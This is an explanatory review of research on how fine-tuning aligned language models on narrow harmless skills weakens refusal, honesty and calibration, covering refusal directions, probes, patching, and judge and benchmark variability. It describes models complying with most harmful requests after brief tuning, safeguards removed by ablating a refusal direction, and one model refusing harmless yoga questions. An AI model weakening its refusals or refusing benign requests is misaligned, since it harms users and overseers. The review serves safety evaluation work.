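# How training a language model on a narrow skill can weaken refusal, honesty and calibration

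## How a new skill can displace an older disposition inside a model

Narrow capability training is the further training of an aligned language model on harmless data for one skill or domain, such as mathematics, code or medical questions. An aligned model is one that its developers have already trained to follow instructions and decline harmful ones. The extra training usually improves the skill, but in some models it also weakens a disposition, meaning a stable tendency in how the model responds. Such a model then refuses less often, fabricates more, or expresses more confidence than its accuracy warrants. The data doesn't explicitly train the model to behave this way, and researchers disagree about why the change happens and how predictable it is.

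In a typical case, training on school mathematics made some models more likely to give harmful responses. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, trained eight open models on GSM8K, a set of more than 7,400 elementary-school word problems with worked solutions. They gave each model the same 300 harmful requests before and after training, on subjects from malware to fraud. GPT-4.1 scored every response from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful. The share of harmful responses rose by 11.28 percentage points in Mistral-7B and by 8.70 in Qwen3-4B. Yan and colleagues call this rise reasoning-induced misalignment. In four of the eight models, the share moved by less than one percentage point, about the size of the random variation in their measurements. Any explanation of the rise also has to account for why these models showed no clear change.

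### What a skill and a disposition share

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each token from those before it. It keeps a vector for each token position, with anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of entries, or dimensions. Each layer reads this vector and adds its output to it, and the running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Whatever one layer writes stays there until another layer deletes it. Space in the stream is scarce. A single layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the layers up to that point have a hundred neurons for every dimension.

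Attention heads and MLP neurons both write to the stream. An attention head moves information between positions by giving each earlier token a weight, reading from those tokens in proportion, and adding the result at the current position. An MLP neuron works within one position. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes the output of a block of these neurons as the sum Σ nᵤwᵤ, where nᵤ is how strongly neuron u responds to a pattern in the stream and wᵤ is the vector it adds. Training can change the pattern, the vector or both. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A refusal begins when an opening such as "I'm sorry" scores higher than one such as "Sure".

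Much of the research on these models assumes that each feature, or property of the text, varies along a direction in activation space. If feature i has strength xᵢ and direction Wᵢ, the stream holds the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, and a later layer recovers feature i by projecting that sum onto Wᵢ. The recovery is exact only when the directions are at right angles to one another, and an n-dimensional space can contain at most n such directions.

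Models can store more features than that by letting directions overlap, an arrangement known as superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The overlap causes interference. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature of strength 1 also registers on each neighbour at cos 72°, about 0.31, even when the neighbour is absent. Larger spaces can hold many more features with little interference, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. These networks were tiny, though, and Elhage and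 colleagues thought it very unclear how much would carry over to real ones.

Which features overlap depends partly on how often they occur together. According to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), features in toy models overlap less if they tend to be active at the same time than if they don't. Arithmetic word problems and requests for malware rarely appear in the same text, so by this reasoning a model's performance suffers little when its features for arithmetic and refusal overlap. The problem may appear only later, when someone trains the model on mathematics alone. That training alters the shared directions, and no example in the data penalises the side effect on refusal.

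*Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, in which features share dimensions because they are related in the data. Structural overlap should recur in any model trained on similar text, but incidental overlap could differ between models, and a forecast that worked for one would then be of little use for another.

Features can also compete without overlapping, because each layer normalises the residual stream before reading it. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries and divides by their standard deviation, while RMSNorm, used in Llama 2 and many later models, only divides by the root mean square. Either way, the resulting vector has a roughly fixed length, so one component can take up more of it only if the others take up less. Suppose the refusal component has length 3 and everything else, at right angles to it, has length 4. The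 whole vector then has length 5, and the refusal share is 0.6. If training stretches everything else to 10 and leaves refusal at 3, the whole vector grows to about 10.4 and the refusal share drops to 0.29, so the next layer receives the refusal signal at about half its previous strength.

The way training changes a model's dispositions depends on the method. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example answers by raising the probability of each token in them. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own solutions, and training reinforces those whose final answer passes an automatic check. Both can run with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and adds the product of two small low-rank matrices to each chosen weight matrix. At rank 32, a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries needs about 262,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million.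 Yan and colleagues fine-tuned their models with LoRA at this rank, so a model can lose refusal without having all its weights retrained.

Researchers have known about the underlying problem since 1989, when Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add 1 to other numbers and then to add 2. As French (1999) recounts in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, accuracy on the first set of sums fell from 100% to 20% within five trials of the second and to zero by the fifteenth. McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic interference and attributed it to the single set of shared weights that also lets such networks generalise. Speakers at a workshop a few years later asked whether it could be predicted, and French reported in *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks* that it was worst when the internal representations of old and new items overlapped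 strongly and the network made large errors on the new items.

### Three dispositions that training can weaken

Refusal is the tendency to decline harmful requests. It is usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a judge (normally another language model) finds the model fulfilled. Refusal is the disposition whose internal workings have been studied most. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted its average activations on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones, which gave a single direction that controlled refusal. Removing this direction made the models stop refusing harmful requests, and adding more of it made them refuse harmless ones. One model, for example, declined to list the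 health benefits of yoga because yoga can be dangerous.

Later work found more than one refusal direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reported refusal directions that form cones of up to five dimensions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) found distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal, although steering along any of them raised the refusal rate in much the same way.

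Honesty has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) divide it into self-knowledge, the ability to tell what the model knows from what it does not, and faithful self-expression, which means answering accordingly. Developers often teach it by training a model to reply "I don't know" to questions beyond its knowledge. The main difficulty, according to *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024), is working out which questions those are. A model that loses this kind of honesty invents a plausible answer where it would once have admitted ignorance.

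Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model attaches 90% confidence to a large batch of answers and 60% are right, it is overconfident by 30 points on that batch. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by confidence, measures the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size.

A model can lose refusal, honesty or calibration and keep the others. For example, it might decline every question about invented people but be overconfident in its answers about real ones. It might also give well-calibrated confidence estimates while explaining how to commit fraud. But refusal and honesty share some mechanisms. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built matched prompts that a model should decline either because it cannot know the answer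 or because giving it would do harm. One template asks for the phone number of either a fictional target or a real, sensitive one.

Across six models, the directions for safety refusals and knowledge refusals had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). Son and colleagues also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input. Probes trained on safety refusals recognised knowledge refusals with 80 to 86% accuracy, but probes trained on knowledge refusals recognised safety refusals with 58 to 63% accuracy, not far above guessing. The parts specific to each kind of refusal appeared mainly in the upper layers. Damage to the shared part could therefore weaken both refusal and honesty, while damage in the upper layers could weaken only one, so a good score on one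 is weak evidence about the other.

### Erased or overridden

When a disposition disappears from a model's answers, it may have been erased, meaning the internal signal behind it is gone, or overridden, meaning the signal remains but no longer determines the output. An overridden disposition can be recovered by restoring the signal's influence, without teaching the model the disposition again as erasure would require.

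Probes can show whether a model's internal signal for a behaviour remains after fine-tuning weakens that behaviour. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, and its honesty fell markedly. They then took probes trained on the original model to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, and found that these still worked on the tuned model without retraining. Sixty training steps on honesty data also restored much of the lost honesty. Shi and colleagues concluded that the tuned model had kept its self-knowledge but failed to express it.

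The probe result supports that argument better than the fast recovery does, though a probe shows only that information is present, and the model may not use it. Psychologists have long treated the time needed to relearn something as a sign of how much memory remains, and researchers applied the idea to neural networks. French notes that many networks relearned "forgotten" items very quickly, but that later work found cases in which they did not. Sixty steps could also be enough to teach the model a new habit of declining, even if it retained none of the old knowledge.

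Activation patching tests whether an activation causes a behaviour by copying it from one run or model into another and checking whether the behaviour follows. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the same harmful prompts through an aligned model and a copy trained further on 100 harmless examples. They swapped the residual stream between the two models one layer at a time, at the position where the reply begins. For each swap, they recorded the margin between the highest-scoring refusal token and the highest-scoring compliance token, which is positive when the refusal token scores higher.

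They also measured both scores at every layer without intervening. In the tuned copy, the refusal score still climbed through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended higher. They say refusal was overridden in that copy. This fits an earlier result by Zhao and colleagues, summarised in *Minionese* (2026), that harm detection and refusal lie along separable directions in a model, and that the model can still detect a harmful request after it has stopped refusing.

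### Competition and its rival explanations

Extra training can make a model refuse less in any of four ways, and published work does not always distinguish between them.

The claim under test is that learning a new skill itself weakens an older disposition, because both draw on the same limited resources. Yan and colleagues propose that reasoning and safety compete for the same neurons. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025), a theoretical paper, relates the size of the trade-off to how similar the safety data and skill data are, how much they overlap, and how sensitive the model is to small weight changes around its aligned state. If competition is the cause, the skill should improve, the disposition should weaken further as the model learns more of the skill, and abilities unrelated to either should mostly hold.

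Refusal could also weaken through general damage, without any competition between the new skill and the old disposition. Training that is too long or too aggressive can degrade a model broadly, and refusal may be among the first behaviors to weaken. Yan and colleagues tested a version of this explanation. They kept the text of the mathematics problems but replaced the task with copying earlier passages, which requires no reasoning. Harmful responses changed by −0.05 points, compared with +5.27 points with the reasoning data, so exposure to the wording of mathematics problems is evidently not the cause. The control is less conclusive about general damage, because copying is easy and may have changed the weights less than learning to solve problems did.

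The experiment by Guo and colleagues is ambiguous in another way. Their 100 examples came from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions rather than exercises in one skill. In their tests, such training raised the attack success rate to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by about 10%. Uniform damage is hard to reconcile with such unequal losses. But the results show no skill gain that could have displaced refusal, so they are more useful as evidence of how fragile refusal is than of whether a new skill competes with it.

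Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour after training on narrow data that is itself flawed, such as insecure code or bad advice. According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), common countermeasures may hide the misbehaviour until a particular context triggers it, without removing it. It is also not always clear whether data counts as flawed. Yan and colleagues had another model rewrite the worked solutions in their mathematics data in two versions. One took mental shortcuts, such as looking for easy confirmation of a first guess, and the other avoided them. Training on the shortcuts raised the rate of harmful responses in all eight models, though in one by only 0.29 points. Training on the careful version lowered it in five. Yan and colleagues hold that this is not emergent misalignment, because the shortcuts neither produced wrong answers nor contained anything harmful. One could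 object that careless reasoning is also a flaw, and that the models learned it along with the mathematics.

The remaining possibility is that someone deliberately removed the model's safeguards, by training it on harmful examples or altering its weights so that it stops refusing. This possibility matters most for a model of unknown origin. Arditi and colleagues showed that this sort of intervention can leave other abilities almost unchanged, so intact scores on those abilities do not rule it out. The training data, where available, are better evidence. Toxicity filters can catch explicitly harmful examples, but *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that harmless-looking samples that weaken safety usually pass them. A clean filter report is therefore evidence against deliberate training on explicitly harmful examples, but not against accidental loss of safeguards.

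### The order of work

To tell these explanations apart, researchers need records from before training that can't be reconstructed afterwards. They need baseline measurements of the skill, refusal, honesty, calibration and a few unrelated abilities. Each measurement has to be repeated, because a half-point change can't be distinguished from noise if the results vary by a point between runs. Researchers also need to keep the original weights, since patching and probe transfer both compare the tuned model with the original.

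The next step is to write down a forecast of which disposition will change, in which direction and by roughly how much. Many of the proposed mechanisms can explain a loss once it is known, and only a forecast made in advance shows whether one of them could have predicted it. Checkpoints saved during training show whether the disposition weakens as the skill improves or only after the skill has stopped improving. A later decline would suggest general damage. The change in the disposition during a parallel run on similar text without the skill, like the copying task, can be subtracted from the change in the main run.

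The comparison then repeats the baseline with the same prompts, judge and settings. Diagnosis takes the most work and makes sense only for a loss that clearly exceeds the noise. It starts with whether training erased or overrode the disposition, because that determines where in the model to look for the cause.

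## Measuring whether refusal has been lost, and whether it is erased or overridden

In 2023 Qi and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat gave more harmful responses after fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, two collections of general instructions with no harmful content. Later experiments have found everything from no change in refusal to an almost complete loss. The models and training data explain part of that range, and the rest comes from the test prompts, the judge that scores the responses, the training settings and chance. A single before-and-after figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the prompts, judge and settings used, and how much the results vary by chance.

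### A procedure for measuring the loss

The basic test is to send a fixed set of harmful prompts to the original and tuned models, with the same settings, and count how many requests each fulfils. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) gives a good small example. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 2,000 problems from GSM8K and tested it on 420 harmful prompts from three public collections. They added 350 harmless prompts because a model that declines everything would look safe on harmful prompts alone. They repeated the experiment five times, each with a new sample of problems and a new random start. A language model from a different family judged the answers.

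Public prompts can miss the harms that matter most for the task a model was fine-tuned for. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) trained a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general harmful prompts fell from 91.5% to 87.5%. On prompts about fair lending, the share of answers that invoked protected attributes such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. The assistant had refused only 8.3% of those prompts before training and refused none afterwards, so its refusal rate on them would have shown little of the change. Fine-tuning can also make a model too compliant in one language and too quick to refuse in another, so a model that will be used in several languages needs to be tested in each.

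The judge should read the whole answer. A simpler method searches for phrases such as "I'm sorry", but according to *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, it undercounts refusals in fine-tuned models by an amount that depends on each model's style. A model that has only learned to decline in different words then appears to refuse less.

A judge that reads only the opening of an answer can make the opposite error and count a harmful answer as a refusal. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, fine-tuned a code model on harmful examples and sent it 110 harmful requests. For 32 of them, the model's probability of opening with a refusal was 0.9 or higher, yet 22 of those 32 answers went on to give harmful content. Narrow capability training may produce such answers less often, since its data contain nothing harmful.

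Some answers neither refuse nor help. When Seth and colleagues asked about diverting controlled drugs, a model fine-tuned on medical consultations repeated a stock sentence about regulations. A model trained on true-or-false questions may answer a harmful request with the single word "FALSE", and automated judges are unreliable on such fragments. It is best to count incoherent answers separately. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, helps to identify them. If there are many, the training has probably damaged the model's ability to write, and may have damaged other abilities too.

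A reply that fulfills a request may also do little harm. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model that was asked for political insults and replied with a gloomy remark about the economy. The study's judge counted the request as fulfilled, though a toxicity classifier scored the reply at only 0.04 out of 1. Reporting a graded harmfulness score alongside the attack success rate distinguishes a model that has become more willing to help from one whose help is dangerous.

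Capability scores have to come from the same checkpoints as the refusal scores. Otherwise someone could report a training run's best skill score alongside its worst refusal score, even though the two came from versions of the model that behave quite differently. Seth and colleagues tested each model on instruction-following and on how well it predicted ordinary text. For most kinds of training, they also tested the skill itself, using GSM8K for mathematics, for example. One method for repairing refusal cut GSM8K accuracy to zero, which refusal scores would not have shown.

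Researchers need to repeat the training with several random seeds because chance can change the result substantially. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two open models on Alpaca and Dolly with five seeds each and tested them on the 440 harmful prompts of SORRY-Bench. After four passes through Dolly, Llama-3.2-1B fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. The team also ran the benchmark five times on a single tuned model, sampling its words at random, as deployed models usually do. Its results generally varied more than the original model's, so repeated tests of the original alone would underestimate the noise in the comparison.

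The choice of prompts also adds uncertainty. Both models receive the same n prompts. Let b be the number that only the tuned model fulfils, and c the number that only the original fulfils. The change in attack success rate is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is roughly √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n. With 420 prompts, b = 30 and c = 9, the rate rises by 5.0 points, with a standard error of about 1.5. The rise is more than three times its standard error, but if seeds can differ by nine points, a five-point rise from one training run is still inconclusive.

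A control run on neutral data shows how much of the change comes from the training process itself. Fraser and colleagues kept the questions in Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the supplied answers with ones written by Llama-3.2-1B, the model they were about to train. The model trained on its own answers was much less harmful than the one trained on the supplied answers. LoRA, reduced numerical precision and other features of the set-up were therefore not the main cause of the latter's harmfulness. But a model already gives its own answers a high probability, so training on them probably changes the weights less. A control is more persuasive if its weights end up about as far from the original as the main run's do, which researchers can check by comparing the norms of the two weight changes. For a mathematics model, Yan and colleagues' copying task matches the main run's text more closely because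 it keeps the wording of the problems.

### How the benchmark and the judge change the verdict

The same model can look safe on one benchmark and unsafe on another. Seth and colleagues used seven benchmarks and found that a version of Llama-3.1-8B they had fine-tuned on medical data refused 79.5% of harmful requests on HarmBench but only 22.1% on AdvBench. After training on GSM8K, a model can even score as safer than the original on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another.

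Guo and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra refusal training and then fine-tuned it on 100 harmless examples. On HEx-PHI, a set of harmful prompts, the attack success rate was 6.2% for the original model, 0% after the refusal training and 59.6% after the harmless examples. On StrongREJECT, another set, the rates were 55.2%, 9.5% and 53.0%. The harmless examples therefore left the model far worse at refusing than the original on HEx-PHI, but on StrongREJECT they only removed what the refusal training had added.

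Judges introduce similar disagreements. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) points out that a judge's score depends not only on the tested model but also on the judge's instructions and on how the evaluators count disputed answers. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested judges that work from a written safety policy. Moving an exception to another place in the policy, without changing its meaning, flipped 6% to 9% of verdicts. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one flipped 32% to 71%. Two groups could therefore report very different losses of refusal for the same model only because one used a stricter policy.

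A judge that errs equally often on both models distorts a before-and-after comparison less than one whose errors change with the model. Suppose a model truly fulfils a share p of harmful requests. The judge catches a share s of these and wrongly flags a share f of the safe answers. The measured rate is then

sp + f(1 − p).

Suppose a model complies with 10% of the requests it should refuse (p = 0.10), and the grader counts 90% of compliant responses (s = 0.90) and 5% of refusals (f = 0.05) as compliance. The measured compliance rate is then 13.5%. If fine-tuning changes only the model's style, and the new style raises f to 0.15, the measured rate rises nine points to 22.5%, even though the model refuses as often as before.

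Errors of this size are realistic. *Know Thy Judge* reports that changes to an answer, such as its style, can shift a judge's error rate by up to 0.24. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an audit based on 6,642 human-verified labels, found that the usual checks on judges don't account for how much writing style differs between models or how much attacks distort it. Fine-tuning on worked solutions or short answers routinely changes a model's style.

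People can correct for this by labelling a sample of answers from both models without knowing which model wrote each answer. The labels give separate values of s and f for each model, and the true rate is then (measured rate − f) / (s − f). Researchers should fix the benchmarks, the judge and its instructions before training, so that nobody can choose among them after seeing the results.

### The collapse after 100 examples

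Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 100 to 5,000 examples from Alpaca or Dolly, either by updating all the weights or by using LoRA at rank 32. GPT-4o mini judged the models' answers to HEx-PHI. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, and two easier question sets. The table gives their results for Alpaca in per cent, averaged over two seeds. ASR is the attack success rate.

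| Model and method | ASR before | ASR, 100 examples | ASR, 5,000 examples | MMLU before | MMLU, 100 examples | MMLU, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, all weights | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 68.6 | 55.0 | 28.0 |
| Llama, LoRA | 6.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 | 68.6 | 68.2 | 65.3 |
| Qwen, all weights | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 74.3 | 69.7 | 50.6 |
| Qwen, LoRA | 7.3 | 4.5 | 9.1 | 74.3 | 74.2 | 71.7 |

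Refusal collapsed after only 25 weight updates, which is five passes through 100 examples at the batch size used. Training on Dolly had much the same effect as training on Alpaca, raising the attack success rate to 66.9% in Llama and 73.6% in Qwen.

Extra refusal training beforehand gave little protection. Llama models trained on 256 or about 10,000 examples of refusal fulfilled none of the HEx-PHI requests at first, but after training on 100 Alpaca examples they fulfilled 85.7% and 59.6% respectively. Refusal was also fragile when taught by direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. A Llama model aligned this way went from fulfilling none of the requests to fulfilling 67.0%.

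LoRA prevented the early collapse in the original models but not the later one in Llama. Guo and colleagues also tried adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation (ASAM), a training method for finding weights where small changes have little effect on the loss. It helped much less in Llama, where the attack success rate still reached 63.3% after 100 examples. In Qwen it roughly halved the rate, to 32.7%, but the benefit was gone by 5,000 examples.

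*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) provides an independent check. After one epoch of LoRA fine-tuning on Dolly, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a harmfulness score of 0.300 ± 0.040 on HEx-PHI, substantially higher than before training. This score measures how harmful the answers are, so it can't be compared directly with an attack success rate. Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters also became more harmful, with scores of 0.204 and 0.224, so the effect is not confined to the smallest models.

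Filtering out the training examples that conflict most with refusal would not have preserved it in tests by Guo and colleagues. They were testing a common explanation, that a few unusual examples cause most of the loss because they push the weights in directions that conflict with refusal. They trained Llama on 100 examples with little such conflict, according to two published measures, and the attack success rate still rose above 52% in all three versions of the model. Conflict may still affect the size of the loss. Low-conflict examples chosen by one measure did less damage than random ones in every version. Those chosen by the other did less in two versions but more in the third, where the attack success rate was 70.6%, against 63.4% for random examples.

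### General damage as a rival explanation

Guo and colleagues argue that training disrupted refusal in particular and left most of the model's knowledge intact. The MMLU scores make this doubtful for Llama. The original model scored 43.6 points above the roughly 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. When all the weights were trained, it lost almost a third of this margin after 100 examples and over nine tenths after 5,000. Scores on the two easier tests also fell after 100 examples, from 83.7% to 75.3% and from 82.2% to 70.4%. No measured skill improved, so training may simply have damaged the model.

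Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that poor training settings cause much of the refusal loss that others attribute to harmless data. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly and varied the learning rate, the batch size and the number of examples that contribute to each update. Better settings cut the attack success rate from 16.0% to 4.6%, with similar helpfulness scores. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, the model diverged early in training and the attack success rate stayed high. Guo and colleagues used this rate when they trained all the weights, though on newer models that may tolerate it better.

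Kim and colleagues obtained their headline figures by keyword matching, which the style of the responses can distort, so the true improvement may differ. The training data also matters, not just the training settings. When they trained on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another general instruction set, the attack success rate was 0%, compared with 16.0% for Dolly and 18.5% for Alpaca. Helpfulness was higher than with Dolly and about the same as with Alpaca.

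Two of Guo and colleagues' results are harder to attribute to general damage. In Qwen, training on 100 examples raised the attack success rate by 56 points, while MMLU fell by less than five points and one of the easier tests by less than one. In the Llama model with 256 examples of extra refusal training, LoRA training on 5,000 examples raised the rate from 0% to 58.8%, while MMLU fell from 66.5% to 64.5%. Refusal was clearly more fragile than knowledge in these cases, but this does not show that competition with a new skill was the cause.

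The most direct test would be to repeat the experiment at lower learning rates until MMLU no longer falls. If refusal still collapsed, general damage to the model would not adequately explain it. A second control could add random changes to the original weights, with the same norm as the changes from training. If refusal failed as often as it did after training, the content of the training data would hardly matter.

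Alpaca and Dolly teach no particular skill, so results from training on narrow capabilities are more direct evidence about competition. Seth and colleagues trained four models with one fixed LoRA recipe and compared refusal rates averaged over seven benchmarks. In 15 of the 16 combinations of model and training data, the trained model refused less than the original. Training on mathematics lowered the refusal rate by 0 to 5.6 points, and training on Dolly lowered it by 26 to 44. Training on code lowered it by 0.3 points in Qwen3-4B and by 64.5 in Llama-3.2-3B. Each combination had only one training run, so the changes after mathematics could be noise, but the difference between the two models after code training is too large to dismiss as noise. A forecast based only on the subject of the training data would have been badly wrong for one of them.

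### Looking for the refusal signal

If a model refuses less often, the next step is to check whether the internal signal for refusal remains. Guo and colleagues examined the Llama model that had received about 10,000 examples of refusal, before and after training on 100 Alpaca examples. They didn't examine the original model, whose attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4%, so their evidence about the internal signal applies to that model only by analogy.

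They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as if the model had to answer at that point. For a harmful prompt x, let h_ℓ(x) be the stream after layer ℓ at the position where the reply begins, and let W_U be the matrix that turns the stream into token scores. The scores at layer ℓ are

z_ℓ(x) = W_U RMSNorm(h_ℓ(x)).

With R and C as the chosen sets of refusal and compliance tokens, the refusal margin at layer ℓ is

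m_ℓ(x) = max over t in R of z_ℓ(x)_t − max over t in C of z_ℓ(x)_t.

The average margin became positive near the output in the model with refusal training but never did in the tuned copy, although the tuned copy's refusal score still climbed.

The margin shows that compliance tokens ended up scoring higher than refusal tokens, but the rising refusal score is weak evidence that the refusal signal survived. Adding the same number to every token's score leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so a rising score means little unless it rises relative to other tokens' scores. The scores also came only from harmful prompts. If the refusal score rises just as much when the prompt asks for a cake recipe, the rise isn't a response to harm. Running harmless prompts through the same analysis, and comparing refusal tokens with neutral tokens as well as compliance tokens, would settle this.

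The patching experiment tests causes more directly. For each layer ℓ, Guo and colleagues calculated how much of the lost margin returned when the tuned model received the earlier model's stream:

Effect(ℓ) = (m_patched − m_tuned) / (m_original − m_tuned).

Each m is the average margin at the output, and "original" means the model before tuning on the Alpaca examples. An effect of 1 means the patch restored the whole margin. The effect grew with depth and reached 96.9% at the final layer. The reverse patch, from the tuned model into the original, turned the margin negative. Guo and colleagues conclude that the final layer is the main cause of the change.

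The patch can't support that conclusion. The residual stream after the final layer contains the output of every layer, and only the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix W_U come after it. Copying the whole vector from one model to the other therefore carries over nearly everything that determines the first token, and the effect would be exactly 100% if those two components were identical in both models. The result would be close to 100% even if all the damage were in layer 5. The patch also tests only the start of the reply, and Tian and colleagues found that a refusal at the start often doesn't last.

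A more informative patch would replace only what the final layer adds to the stream, leaving the sum from earlier layers unchanged. If that restored most of the margin, the cause would plausibly be in the final layer. The same test on each attention block and each block of MLP neurons would show whether the cause is in a few places or spread across many.

The other evidence for a late cause comes from Fisher information, which measures how strongly small changes in the weights affect the model's outputs. Guo and colleagues took 100 harmful prompts with refusals as target answers. For each block of weights, they calculated the gradient gᵢ of the log-probability of target i, which gives the direction and rate of its fastest increase. The Fisher value along a unit vector v in weight space is the average of (v · gᵢ)², and they call its largest value over all directions the block's sharpness.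 After training on 100 Alpaca examples, sharpness rose 11.2-fold for refusal and 1.2-fold for science questions in the final layer's down-projection, the matrix that holds the vectors MLP neurons add to the stream.

They use this contrast to explain why refusal is more fragile than knowledge, as part of a wider theory about curvature. But the rise in sharpness could just as easily be a result of lost refusal as a cause. For a single token with probability p, the gradient with respect to that token's own score is 1 − p. If p falls from 0.99 to 0.5, the gradient grows from 0.01 to 0.5, and its square grows 2,500-fold. A model that has stopped refusing gives refusals a lower probability, so its measured sharpness would tend to rise regardless of why it stopped. This does not explain the middle layers, where sharpness fell further during the same training, so there may be a real difference between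 early and late layers. Measurements at checkpoints within the 25 updates would show whether sharpness rose before refusal began to fail.

The refusal training had also lowered the model's sharpness to roughly a hundredth of its earlier level in most layers before it was trained on the Alpaca examples. Low sharpness should mean that small weight changes have little effect, yet refusal collapsed within 25 updates. Either the updates were too large for this measure to apply, or sharpness before the Alpaca training is a poor guide to how fragile refusal is.

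### What recovery and probes can establish

A small number of safety examples restored refusal. Guo and colleagues found that after training on 100 harmless examples, 10 safety examples brought the attack success rate down to 0% in both model families. After training on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Starting the reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" also reduced the rate without any further training, from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model with about 10,000 examples of refusal training, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the one with 256.

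Both results are consistent with refusal having been overridden, but both have other possible explanations. A model that has learned only how English works will also tend to continue an apology with a refusal, so the opening phrase could have its effect without a surviving safety mechanism. The quick recovery could mean that refusal is easy to learn from nothing. The study's benchmarks also don't test whether the recovered models still answer harmless requests, so some of them may have learned to refuse too much. In the two models with the most refusal training, recovery after 5,000 examples also lowered accuracy on yes-or-no reading questions by 10.6 and 13.0 points. A fair comparison would give the same 10 examples to a model that had never learned to refuse. If that model needed many more examples to reach the same refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts, the quick recovery would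 be good evidence that some of the safety mechanism had survived.

Probes give firmer evidence for a narrower claim, that models can almost entirely stop refusing and still carry the information that a request is harmful. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 300 harmful examples, and the models then fulfilled 96.97% to 98.48% of the harmful cybersecurity requests in a standard test. At each layer of the fine-tuned models, the researchers trained probes to separate 300 harmful requests from 300 harmless ones. In the late layers, the probes' AUC (the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one) stayed above 0.97.

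Tian and colleagues trained new probes for each model, and they note that this does not prove that the original safety mechanism is intact. A new probe will find any difference between the two sets of requests, including differences in subject or vocabulary that never affected whether the model refused. A stricter test is to train a probe on the original model and apply it unchanged to the tuned one, as Shi and colleagues did for honesty. If the probe still works, the information remains in the same form. If it fails but a new probe succeeds, the information is now encoded differently, and the layers that once used it may no longer be able to.

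Models represent harm and refusal separately, so showing that one signal survives does not show that the other does. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that activations at the last token of the user's instruction grouped by whether the request was harmful, while activations at the last token of the whole prompt, just before the reply, grouped by whether the model was about to refuse.

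To check that harmfulness and refusal were different signals, Zhao and colleagues followed each harmless request with a question asking whether the request could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer to yes, while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left the answer unchanged. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions left the harmfulness signal largely unchanged. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* also concludes that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour without erasing it, but bases this on the shape of the loss rather than on activations.

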